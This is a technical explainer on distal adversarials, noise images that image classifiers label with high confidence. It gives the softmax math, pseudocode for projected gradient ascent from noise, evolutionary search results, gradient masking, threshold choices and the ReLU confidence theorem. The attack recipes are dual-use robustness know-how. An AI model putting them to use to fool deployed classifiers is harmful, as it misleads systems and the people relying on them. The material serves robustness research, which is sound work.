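# Distal adversarials: noise images that classifiers label with high confidence

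## What a distal adversarial is

A distal adversarial is an image that looks like noise, or like nothing in particular, but that an image classifier assigns to one of its classes with high confidence. Researchers usually make one by starting from random pixels and changing them until the classifier's confidence in a chosen class, such as "car", passes a threshold such as 90%. Distal adversarials are a type of adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Unlike the best-known adversarial examples, which are real photographs with changes too small to see, distal adversarials are not based on photographs.

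### Images, confidence and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), every possible image of that size is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Almost all of these images look like television static. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, uses this format. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, uses 28 × 28 greyscale images, which have 784 numbers each.

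An image classifier takes these numbers in and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits are z_1 to z_K, the probability of class y given the image x is

p(y|x) = exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Here, "confidence" means this probability. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the confidence in the first class is about 0.94. Raising the first logit to 7 increases it to 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident predictions to the exponential function used to compute these probabilities, which grows so fast that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal.

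The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 105, 102 and 101 give the same 0.94 as before, so a high confidence means that one class scored well above the others, but the image may still not fit that class. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, so the classifier has no output for "none of these". The closest it can get is equal probabilities, such as 0.1 for each of ten classes.

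To make a distal adversarial, a researcher also needs the gradient of the confidence with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is another list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the confidence rises as one pixel value increases. Training a network also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The researcher repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction of the gradient, a procedure called gradient ascent.

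### Far from the data, or close to it

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, use "distal adversarials" for images that do not resemble the training set but that a model still classifies with high confidence. These images typically look like noise, but a confidently classified image of regular stripes or blobs also qualifies if it is far enough from anything in the training data. In their test, they started with random noise, fixed a label and ran gradient ascent until the classifier gave that label a probability of at least 0.9.

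The threshold is a convention, and it is stricter for some classifiers than for others. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also use 0.9 in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They note that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers often give test photographs 95% confidence or more, while classifiers built to resist attack give about 60–70% to the photographs they label correctly. An ordinary classifier that gives a noise image 0.9 is therefore nearly as confident about it as about a typical photograph, while a resistant classifier that does so is considerably more confident about it than about a typical photograph it labels correctly.

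A minimal adversarial example starts from a real image x with a known correct label. In Salvatore and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, no larger than a small limit ε, that makes the classifier's top class for x + δ wrong. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets each of the image's 3,072 pixel values change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on a 256-step brightness scale. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. In practice, researchers report the share on which the strongest known attacks fail, which is always at least as high as the true figure.

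A perturbation that changes every number by the full 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.7 through the cube, while uniform random noise typically lies at a distance of 16 or more from any given photograph. Robust accuracy therefore describes a classifier's behaviour in small boxes around real images, and the noise test begins well outside all of them. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) shows both cases in one diagram. A minimal adversarial example sits just across the nearest border between two classes, while the paper's own images sit deep inside a class's region, far from every training image.

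A classifier should still label a slightly altered photograph of a lion as a lion. But a distal adversarial has no correct label among the classes, so the classifier should not assign high confidence to any of them.

### Raw noise and optimised noise

A researcher can test a classifier on random pixels, or first optimise those pixels to raise the classifier's confidence. The two tests often give opposite results, so reports of "confidence on noise" are hard to interpret unless the reader knows which test the researchers ran.

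Classifiers' confidence on raw noise varies widely across studies. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a digit classifier and counted a probability above 0.5 for any class as an error. The classifier erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. About two thirds of the values in such noise fall outside the 0-to-1 range of real pixels, so these inputs were not strictly images. Hendrycks and Gimpel, with a different network, found a mean confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise and 83% on uniform noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found a mean confidence of only 46% for another digit classifier. They made their noise from shuffled training images and random pixels,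 which they blurred and then stretched back to full contrast.

Noise that a classifier labels with high confidence can still be easy to detect if real images score even higher. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen normal image scores higher than a randomly chosen abnormal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, the digit classifier gave uniform noise a mean confidence of 83%, but the AUROC was 0.99 because real digits almost always scored higher.

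Optimisation also destroys the ranking. Hein and colleagues used 200 gradient steps to search for the version of each noise image with the highest confidence in any class, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The table gives their averages for baseline classifiers, which are networks with ordinary training and no defence. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

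| Training data | Confidence, raw noise | Confidence, optimised noise | AUROC, raw noise | AUROC, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

The MNIST classifier is the clearest case. It assigned low confidence to raw noise, and its confidence separated noise from digits almost perfectly. After optimisation, a real digit received higher confidence than a noise image only about 3% of the time.

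Training a classifier to be unsure about noise does not reliably make it unsure about noise optimised to raise its confidence. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training of a CIFAR-10 classifier and rewarded it for giving every class equal probability on those images. Its confidence fell to 0.100 on raw noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, but was 0.985 on optimised noise. The same training worked on MNIST, where confidence on optimised noise was only 0.102. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but a single gradient step on that noise fooled it again.

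Optimisation also lets the researcher choose the class. Of the raw noise images that fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, about half were classified as frogs and none as airplanes. After one gradient step towards "airplane", the classifier labelled about a quarter of noise samples as airplanes with more than 50% confidence.

### Two acceptable responses

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) describes two acceptable ways for a good classifier to respond when someone runs gradient ascent on noise. It can keep its confidence low, because the image is very far from any natural example in the training data. Its confidence can also rise, provided that the optimisation has turned the noise into something that resembles a real member of the class.

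Schott and colleagues remark that a person shown an unrecognisable image would spread their answer evenly over the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues also want a classifier's output to be nearly uniform for such inputs, and they mention an older remedy, which is to add an extra output for "rubbish".

In the second response, the confidence does pass the threshold, but if the final image looks like a car, "car" is a reasonable label and the image is no longer a distal adversarial. Both responses satisfy the condition that any image that gets high confidence for a class should look like that class. Whether a search stalls at low confidence or arrives at a recognisable car depends on both the classifier and how good the search is.

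Because of that dependence, finding no noise image is much weaker evidence than finding one. A single noise image labelled with 99% confidence shows that a classifier fails, but a stronger search might have found one where a weaker search found none. Both Galloway and colleagues and Schott and colleagues warn that many defences of the time had only blocked the gradients that attacks relied on, without fixing the underlying weakness. The second response is also hard to test because someone has to judge the resemblance, which is a matter of degree.

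Ordinary networks respond in neither way, and researchers call them non-robust. The term usually refers to minimal adversarial examples. A robust classifier keeps the same output when the input changes in ways that mean nothing to a person. This idea extends fairly naturally to noise, because one pattern of static means as little to a person as another, yet moving between them can take the classifier from doubt to near certainty. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) lists confident labels on nonsensical inputs as another common failure of non-robust models. However, a classifier can be robust to small changes without being robust to noise. The strongest defence that Schott and colleagues examined kept nearly 89% accuracy on MNIST under bounded attack but still gave high confidence to unrecognisable images.

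Hein and colleagues treat low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier, because in medical diagnosis, for instance, low confidence is the signal to call in a doctor. One could object that testing a classifier on static is unfair, since it learns only from images that belong to its classes and softmax makes it divide all the probability among them, so its output on static was never supposed to mean anything. This explains why the failure occurs but is less persuasive as an excuse, because softmax doesn't force the probability onto a single class. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from stored reference points, made no errors on their raw noise, although such networks generalise poorly.

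### The names

The idea has had several names. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used "rubbish class" examples for degenerate inputs that a human would not place in any of the training categories, a definition that covers both raw and optimised noise. The same month, Nguyen and colleagues introduced "fooling images" for unrecognisable pictures that they had optimised to get high confidence, often 99% or more. Schott and colleagues introduced "distal adversarials" in 2018, when they proposed a digit classifier meant to give such images low confidence.

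Grathwohl and colleagues made the test better known a year later. They used CIFAR-10 instead of digits, with "car" as the target class. They tested a baseline classifier, an adversarially trained one and their own energy-based model, which also learns how probable an image is. They printed the resulting images side by side, so readers can compare the three classifiers by eye.

*SPOOF* (2025), which repeats the 2014 attacks on modern classifiers, still uses the older name "fooling images". Its searches still reach high confidence from random pixels, and the easiest classifier to fool is ViT-B/16, a transformer, which is the newest type of network in the comparison. Salvatore and colleagues use neither "fooling image" nor "distal adversarial". They run gradient ascent from noise in the same way, but treat each finished image as a sample from the set of all inputs that a network confidently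 assigns to a class.

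## How the images are generated from noise

Researchers usually generate distal adversarials by projected gradient ascent, which is gradient ascent with a projection after each step that brings any out-of-range pixel values back into range.

### The algorithm

Salvatore and colleagues use the following version, for an image with D pixel values between 0 and 1:

```
input: classifier f (returns logits), target class c,
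       step size α, threshold τ, maximum number of steps T

x ← D random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1
t ← 0
while softmax(f(x))[c] < τ and t < T:
    g ← gradient of log softmax(f(x))[c] with respect to x
    x ← x + α · g
    x ← clip(x, 0, 1)
    t ← t + 1
return x
```

The search starts from uniform noise. At each step, it computes the gradient g, multiplies it by the step size α and adds the result to the image, so each pixel value changes in proportion to its gradient. Clipping then sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0, which gives the nearest valid image. The loop ends when the confidence reaches the threshold τ or the number of steps reaches T. It returns an image in both cases, so the researcher has to check whether that image reached the threshold.

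The search follows the gradient of log p, where p is the classifier's confidence. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the two point in the same direction but differ in length. If a classifier gives a noise image a confidence of one in a million for "car", the gradient of p is a million times shorter than that of log p, and a search that followed it with an ordinary step size would barely move.

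In terms of the logits z_k, the gradient is

∇ log p(c|x) = Σ_k p(k|x) · (∇z_c − ∇z_k),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Each step therefore raises the target logit relative to the other logits, and gives most weight to the rivals that currently have the highest probability. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) lists several variants of such attacks. An attacker can follow the gradient of a logit instead of a probability, take one step or many, and stop at a set distance or at a set confidence. Following the target logit alone is less direct, because a step that raises every logit equally leaves the confidence unchanged.

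Attacks on real photographs use almost the same loop. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, write the general step as

x^(k+1) = P_S( x^(k) + η^(k) ∇f(x^(k)) ),

where f is the quantity to increase, η^(k) is the step size and P_S is the projection onto a set S of allowed images. For a minimal adversarial example, S is a small region around one photograph. For a distal adversarial, it is usually the whole cube of valid images. If the attack limits how much each pixel may change, it typically uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount in each step.

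### How far the pixels have to move

Suppose that a classifier has ten classes, that the nine rival logits are equal, and that the target logit is higher by a lead of m. The softmax formula then simplifies to

p = e^m / (e^m + 9).

With no lead, the confidence is 10%. It reaches 90% when e^m = 81, a lead of ln 81, or about 4.39. A confidence of 99% requires a lead of 6.79, and 99.99% requires 11.41. With 1,000 classes and equal scores for all but the target, 90% requires a lead of 9.10, because the softmax denominator includes 999 other classes instead of 9.

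Suppose the lead is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights whose mean absolute value is 0.01. If the search raises every pixel value with a positive weight by s and lowers every one with a negative weight by s, every change increases the lead, which grows by 3,072 × 0.01 × s = 30.72s in total. For the lead to go from 0 to 4.39, s has to be about 0.14, or 36 steps on a 256-step brightness scale. With a mean absolute weight of 0.05, a shift of about 0.03 is enough, which is slightly below 8/255, the usual limit for minimal adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Clipping increases the required shift a little, because a few pixels reach 0 or 1 before they have moved the full distance. For uniform noise and the smaller weights, the shift goes from about 0.14 to 0.155.

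Random changes of the same size have little effect because most of their contributions cancel. If each pixel value moved up or down by 0.14 at random, the lead would typically change by only about 0.08. The gradient gives the right sign for every pixel value, which makes changes of this size about 55 (the square root of 3,072) times as effective.

The example also shows why the maximum number of steps matters. The gradient of the log-confidence here equals the weights times (1 − p), so the steps shrink as the confidence rises. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the step size α is 1, the search needs about 10 steps to go from 10% to 50% confidence, and more than 30 further steps to reach 90%. A limit of 15 steps would stop the search at a confidence of about two thirds, although the classifier could assign a higher one. Real networks are not linear, so their gradients also change as the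 image changes, and the search has to recompute them at each step.

### Evolutionary search

A search can also work without gradients. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues mainly used evolutionary algorithms, which alter images at random and keep the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. They attacked two well-known networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet, trained on MNIST, had an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, gave the wrong top answer for 42.6% of test photographs.

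The algorithm kept an archive of the best image so far for each class. In each iteration, it picked an image from the archive, mutated it and ran the network on the result. The new image replaced the stored image for every class in which it scored higher, so a single run could search for images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once.

Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. The direct encoding stored one grey value per pixel for MNIST, and three colour values for each of 256 × 256 pixels for ImageNet. These images began as uniform noise. Each value had a 10% chance of mutating at first, and the rate halved every 1,000 generations.

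The indirect encoding was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Mutations changed this network instead of individual pixels, so one mutation could alter the whole picture. The nodes of a CPPN compute simple functions that create regular patterns. For instance, a Gaussian function of the horizontal position makes an image symmetrical from left to right, and a sine function of the vertical position makes it repeat from top to bottom. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used CPPNs to breed pictures of recognisable objects by selecting the images they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would also produce recognisable images.

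| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding reached 99.99% confidence for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations, and the images looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding failed for most classes but still produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The CPPN images did much better, with a median confidence of 88.11%, close to the network's median of 86.7% on photographs it classified correctly.

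Dogs and cats were the hardest ImageNet classes to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted less on these animals because ImageNet contains so many pictures of them. They also point to the softmax function, because an image that scores high for one breed of spaniel is likely to score high for others, which makes a large lead hard to get. The example above simplifies this by giving the rival classes equal scores.

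Many of the images also fooled networks that the search had never used. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of the images evolved on one of them, but only about 6% got more than 99% confidence from both. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a network with a different design, to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet. Averaging the outputs of three networks with different designs did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

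### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make a network harder to fool by training it to recognise fooling images. They added 6,000 CPPN images to the MNIST training data as an eleventh class and trained a new network. They then evolved images that fooled the new network, added 1,000 of those and repeated the process until they had trained 15 networks. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the final training set, but images evolved against the last network still received a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but recovered both times.

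Retraining on fooling images worked better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in a normal class. The network's median confidence on newly evolved images then fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining without this overrepresentation did not prevent fooling.

However, the retrained ImageNet network had mostly learned to detect pictures made by CPPNs. It put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images in the new class, although people had bred those images to be recognisable and the network had never trained on any like them. Its resistance to CPPN images is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to optimised static, which has none of their regular patterns.

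### From evolution to gradients

Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on AlexNet. They started from the average ImageNet image, added faint Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, and continued until the confidence in the target class reached 99.99%. Different noise led to different final images. The results were mostly unrecognisable, though blurring the image or shrinking its pixel values after each step gave clearer pictures with somewhat lower confidence.

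Using gradients greatly reduced the computation needed for the search. Goodfellow and colleagues added a multiple of the gradient of p(y|x) to Gaussian noise in a single step. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes, and always for frogs and trucks, so a handful of noise samples was enough to get any class. Evolution had taken up to tens of thousands of generations. They warned that one step may work less well with more classes, because it can also raise the probability of another class.

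Later studies mostly kept gradient ascent but changed almost everything else about the procedure.

| Study | Starting image | Steps | Target class | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Gaussian noise | 1 | Each CIFAR-10 class | After the step |
| Nguyen and colleagues, gradient ascent | Average ImageNet image with faint noise | Until threshold | 20 ImageNet classes | 99.99% |
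| Galloway and colleagues | Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.1) | 100, of size 0.01 | Each MNIST and CIFAR-10 class | After 100 steps |
| Schott and colleagues | Random noise | Until threshold | The digit 1 | 90% |
| Hein and colleagues | Blurred noise at full contrast | 200, of size 0.0075 | Any class | After 200 steps |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | Noise | Not given | Car | 90% |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Uniform noise | Not given | Each CIFAR-10 class, nine ImageNet classes | 90% on CIFAR-10, 80% on ImageNet |

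Step sizes are hard to compare across these studies. If a search uses the full gradient, each step changes the image by an amount that depends on the gradient's length as well as the step size, so the same settings can produce very different changes on two classifiers. If it uses only the gradient's sign, each step changes every pixel value by the step size, so 100 steps of 0.01 can take a pixel across the entire range from 0 to 1. But Galloway and colleagues used a range of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, where the same 100 steps add up to one brightness level. Their networks also standardised the contrast of each image before classifying it, which can make such faint changes matter.

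Hein and colleagues used 200 steps of 0.0075, which add up to 1.5, five times their limit of 0.3 per pixel value, so the search could change direction and recover. It was also stronger than the 40-step search they had used to train their most resistant classifier, which is good practice because a defence may hold only against the exact search used in its training. The test still covers only images within 0.3 of the starting noise. Even if a classifier has low confidence on all of these, a search of the whole cube might find an image further away that it labels with high confidence.

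Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to modify their basic loop. They switched to Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step according to its recent gradients, or added momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps. In some cases they also added random noise to the steps, which can help the search continue when the confidence has stopped rising. Noise and momentum were necessary mostly for the more robust classifiers, so using the same procedure for every classifier may test some of them less strictly than others.

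The best-known comparison, by Grathwohl and colleagues, gives the least detail. It shows results for only one class, "car", and doesn't report the step count, step size or optimiser used in the search. Readers therefore can't tell whether the search took ten times as many steps on their energy-based model, the Joint Energy-based Model (JEM), as on the baseline classifier, or about the same number. "Car" may also be an unusually favourable class for JEM. In their paper, the 100 generated images to which JEM assigned the highest probability density were all cars, and the image-generating runs that lasted longest during training almost always ended in cars. A test on all ten classes would show whether the result depends on the choice of class.

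### Weak searches and masked gradients

On AlexNet, the results depended heavily on the search method. Evolution with the direct encoding reached a median confidence of about 22% after 20,000 generations, while gradient ascent on the same network reached 99.99%. Someone who had tried only evolution with the direct encoding might have wrongly concluded that a large training set protects a network from noise.

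Gradient searches can also fail. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, a tiny change to a grey pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the search never leaves its starting image. Confident noise images may still exist, because larger changes do affect the output. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. One warning sign is that the classifier's confidence is almost the same on "optimised" noise as on raw noise, because the search may have changed nothing.

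Masking can also be partial, so that gradients exist but guide the search poorly. Schott and colleagues measured this on an adversarially trained digit classifier, meaning its training included worst-case altered copies of the training images. They looked for the smallest change, in straight-line distance, that altered the label of a test digit. The median distance was 4.8 with a standard iterative gradient attack, but only 1.4 with an attack that used just the classifier's final decisions. These tests started from real digits, but a search from noise using the same gradients can be misled in the same way.

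Schott and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). To classify an image, ABS searches for the best explanation of that image under each digit, which prevents an attacker from computing the gradients directly. They note that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, so for their tests on real digits they added attacks that estimate the gradient numerically, attacks that need no gradient, and one attack designed for ABS.

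Grathwohl and colleagues also ran gradient-free attacks on JEM, which were less successful than the gradient attack. This suggests that JEM's gradients were usable. But all of these attacks tried to change the labels of real test images, and none started from noise to find an image that JEM would label with high confidence. In the noise test, JEM's images passed 90% confidence and had visible car-like features, so the search had not stalled. A different search might still have reached 90% with an image that looks like static.

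Salvatore and colleagues avoided classifiers with masked gradients because sampling from them would have required much more computation. Their results therefore describe only classifiers on which gradient ascent works reasonably well. Even among these, they could not complete the search for two of the 180 combinations of 18 networks and ten classes. One was dogs for one robust network, and the other was horses for another. These networks could give almost no image 90% confidence in those classes, or the search could have needed a better optimiser. Salvatore and colleagues report both cases as failed optimisations and do not count them as evidence of resistance.

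After such a failure, a researcher can try more starting images, more steps or another optimiser. Evolutionary search and numerical estimates of the gradient are slower, but they still work when the gradient is zero. The researcher can also test images that already fool another classifier, since many of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved transferred between networks.

### What a 90% threshold means

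Even a perfect search would require choosing a confidence threshold, and a threshold of 90% is stricter for adversarially trained classifiers than for ordinary ones. If the other nine classes have equal logits, reaching 90% requires the top logit to lead them by 4.4. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers typically give correctly classified photographs 60–70% confidence, which corresponds to a lead of only 2.6 to 3.0, while the 95% confidence common among ordinary classifiers corresponds to 5.1. These figures are approximate because the other logits are rarely equal.

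An engineer can make the test harder without changing what a classifier has learned. Dividing all of its logits by two keeps the order of the classes, and so the accuracy, the same. But the original logits then need a lead of 8.8 instead of 4.4 to reach 90% confidence. A search with a limited number of steps might then fail, and the classifier would seem more resistant to noise only because its scores are smaller.

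One solution is to set the threshold relative to the classifier's confidence on real images. Schott and colleagues adjusted ABS so that its median confidence on clean test digits was 0.9, so a noise image has to match the confidence of a typical digit to pass. Salvatore and colleagues lowered their threshold to 0.8 for ImageNet, where ordinary classifiers often have confidence of 85% or more on photographs they classify correctly. That threshold is still above the 60–70% typical of robust classifiers.

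Researchers can also drop the threshold and report the confidence after a fixed number of steps. Hein and colleagues did this and used the AUROC to compare that confidence with the same classifier's confidence on real images. Galloway and colleagues also ran a fixed 100 steps, on small digit classifiers they had trained with either a strong penalty on large weights or very low-precision weights. The resulting images resembled plausible digits. Confidence in the examples they describe ranged from about 35% to 78%, so a 90% threshold would have excluded all of them.

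## Why ordinary classifiers become confident on noise

Baseline classifiers are usually less confident on raw noise than on photographs, but modifying the noise by gradient ascent can raise their confidence to nearly 100%. For every class in MNIST and CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues produced noise that undefended classifiers assigned to that class with 100% confidence.

### Softmax cannot express "none of these"

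Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, a photograph with logits of 9, 5 and 2 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" gets the same 98.1% confidence in "cat" as a static image with logits of −1, −5 and −8. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^c, which then cancels:

e^(z_y + c) / Σ_k e^(z_k + c) = e^c · e^(z_y) / (e^c · Σ_k e^(z_k)) = e^(z_y) / Σ_k e^(z_k).

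Low logits for every class could indicate that an image belongs to none of them, but softmax removes that information. Grathwohl and colleagues call the overall level of the logits an extra degree of freedom, and their model, JEM, uses it to represent how probable an image is.

The shared level of the logits can be informative even in an ordinary classifier. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested ImageNet classifiers on 5,879 photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the acceptance threshold set so that 95% of normal ImageNet photographs passed. A vision transformer (ViT) wrongly accepted an average of 51.9% of the outside photographs when the score was confidence, and 37.8% when it was the largest logit.

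However, softmax is only part of the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax in their MNIST network with ten independent sigmoid outputs, so the probabilities for all ten classes could be near zero. The share of Gaussian noise images that got more than 50% for some class fell from 98.35% to 68%, and the average confidence on that 68% was still 87.9%. The network therefore often gave noise a high score for a class even without the comparison between classes that softmax makes.

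### Training covers only the training images

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i|x_i),

where x_1 to x_N are the training images and y_1 to y_N are their labels. A network that gives every correct label 99% confidence has a loss of about 0.01, regardless of its output on any other image. The loss also never quite reaches zero, so a larger lead for the correct class always lowers it a little further.

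CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Even if each of the 3,072 values in an image could only be dark or bright, there would be more than 10^924 possible images. Galloway and colleagues argue that no dataset will ever cover the space away from the training images, and that engineers should instead limit what a network can represent there.

A low training loss doesn't limit a network's output on inputs outside the training data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that some networks can reach the lowest possible training loss with weights that make their outputs arbitrarily large on other inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units could represent a function that resists adversarial examples, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

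Many engineers also use weight decay, which penalises large weights and affects a network's output on every image. Hein and colleagues used it for all their baseline classifiers, but the average confidence on optimised noise was still 1.000.

### Why ReLU networks become confident far away

Hein and colleagues proved that a large family of networks using the rectified linear unit (ReLU) must become confident on inputs far enough from the origin, the point where every pixel value is zero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The proof also covers networks with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, and networks with convolutional layers, skip connections, and average or max pooling.

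For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as this pattern stays the same, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a.

The matrix V has one row, v_k, per class, and a has one constant, a_k, per class. Each on-off pattern applies to a flat-sided region of inputs called a polytope. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A function built from affine pieces like this is called piecewise affine.

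The theorem has one condition, which is that no two rows of V are identical within any region. Then, for almost every input x, there is a class k for which

p(k|αx) → 1 as α → ∞.

Here α is a scaling factor, so αx moves along a ray from the origin through x. The proof has two steps:

1. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in one region forever.
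2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. If k is the class with the largest v_k·x, its confidence is

p(k|αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ_(l≠k) exp(α(v_l − v_k)·x + a_l − a_k)).

Every (v_l − v_k)·x is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1.

The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest v_k·x, and these inputs have zero total volume. The condition on the rows excludes networks in which two classes' scores differ by a constant amount along an entire ray. Hein and colleagues consider such a constant difference very unlikely in a normally trained network.

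Suppose that in the last region, the top class's logit exceeds each of the other nine by 0.5α − 1. The classifier's confidence in that class is 86% at α = 10 and 99.9% at α = 20. If temperature scaling divides all the logits by 10, confidence still reaches 99.9%, but at about α = 182.

Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way, because their scores shrink as the input moves away from all the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that the network's confidence in each of its K classes then approaches 1/K. Both proofs allow training with the same cross-entropy loss, so the difference comes from the architecture.

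### Real images have limited pixel values

The theorem concerns what happens as α goes to infinity, but no pixel value in a valid image can exceed 1. The largest of the 3,072 values in a uniform noise image is typically about 0.9997, so the image can be scaled up by only about 0.03% before that value exceeds 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this limit, the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

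They also measured how far they had to scale 10,000 uniform noise images before their baseline classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, so the scaled inputs were generally not valid images.

Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the scaled images still got more than 95% confidence after they were clipped back to the range from 0 to 1. Scaling and clipping is therefore a way to make distal adversarials without following a gradient. But clipping moves the image off the ray, so the theorem does not predict this result. Clipping also produces unusual noise. At α = 8.1, about 88% of the values become exactly 1, so the image is mostly white with scattered specks.

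The theorem alone therefore does not explain distal adversarials among valid images, such as those that Salvatore and colleagues found by gradient ascent.

Many newer networks are also not piecewise affine. Transformers, for example, usually contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations then has almost no effect on the result. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single such layer keeps a network's output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded however far the input is from the training data. They also showed that without such a layer, some training sets make this average unbounded. Their proofs are for infinitely wide networks trained with a squared-error loss. In small experiments with finite networks, the outputs without layer normalisation kept growing linearly outside the training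 range, while the outputs with it levelled off.

The bound that Ziomek and colleagues derive for networks with layer normalisation matters less for images, because pixel values have a fixed range and any continuous network therefore already has bounded logits on valid images. Their bound also grows with the number of training examples, so it can be far above the logit lead of about 4.4 over every other class that is enough for 90% confidence with ten classes. ViT-B/16, the easiest classifier to fool in *SPOOF*, contains layer normalisation throughout.

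### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that does work inside the cube. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum w·x of n pixel values, and that the weights have a mean absolute value of m. Changing every pixel value by ε, in the direction of the sign of its weight, raises the score by

w·η = εmn,

where η is the list of changes. The change to each pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the total effect grows with n. The earlier example with 3,072 pixel values, in which a shift of 0.14 per value was enough for 90% confidence, is an instance of this.

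Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not linear, behave much like linear models. Engineers choose components such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along the sign of the gradient, their network's logits followed nearly straight lines over long stretches. The wrong labels were stable over a wide range, and the predictions became extreme as the image no longer resembled a digit.

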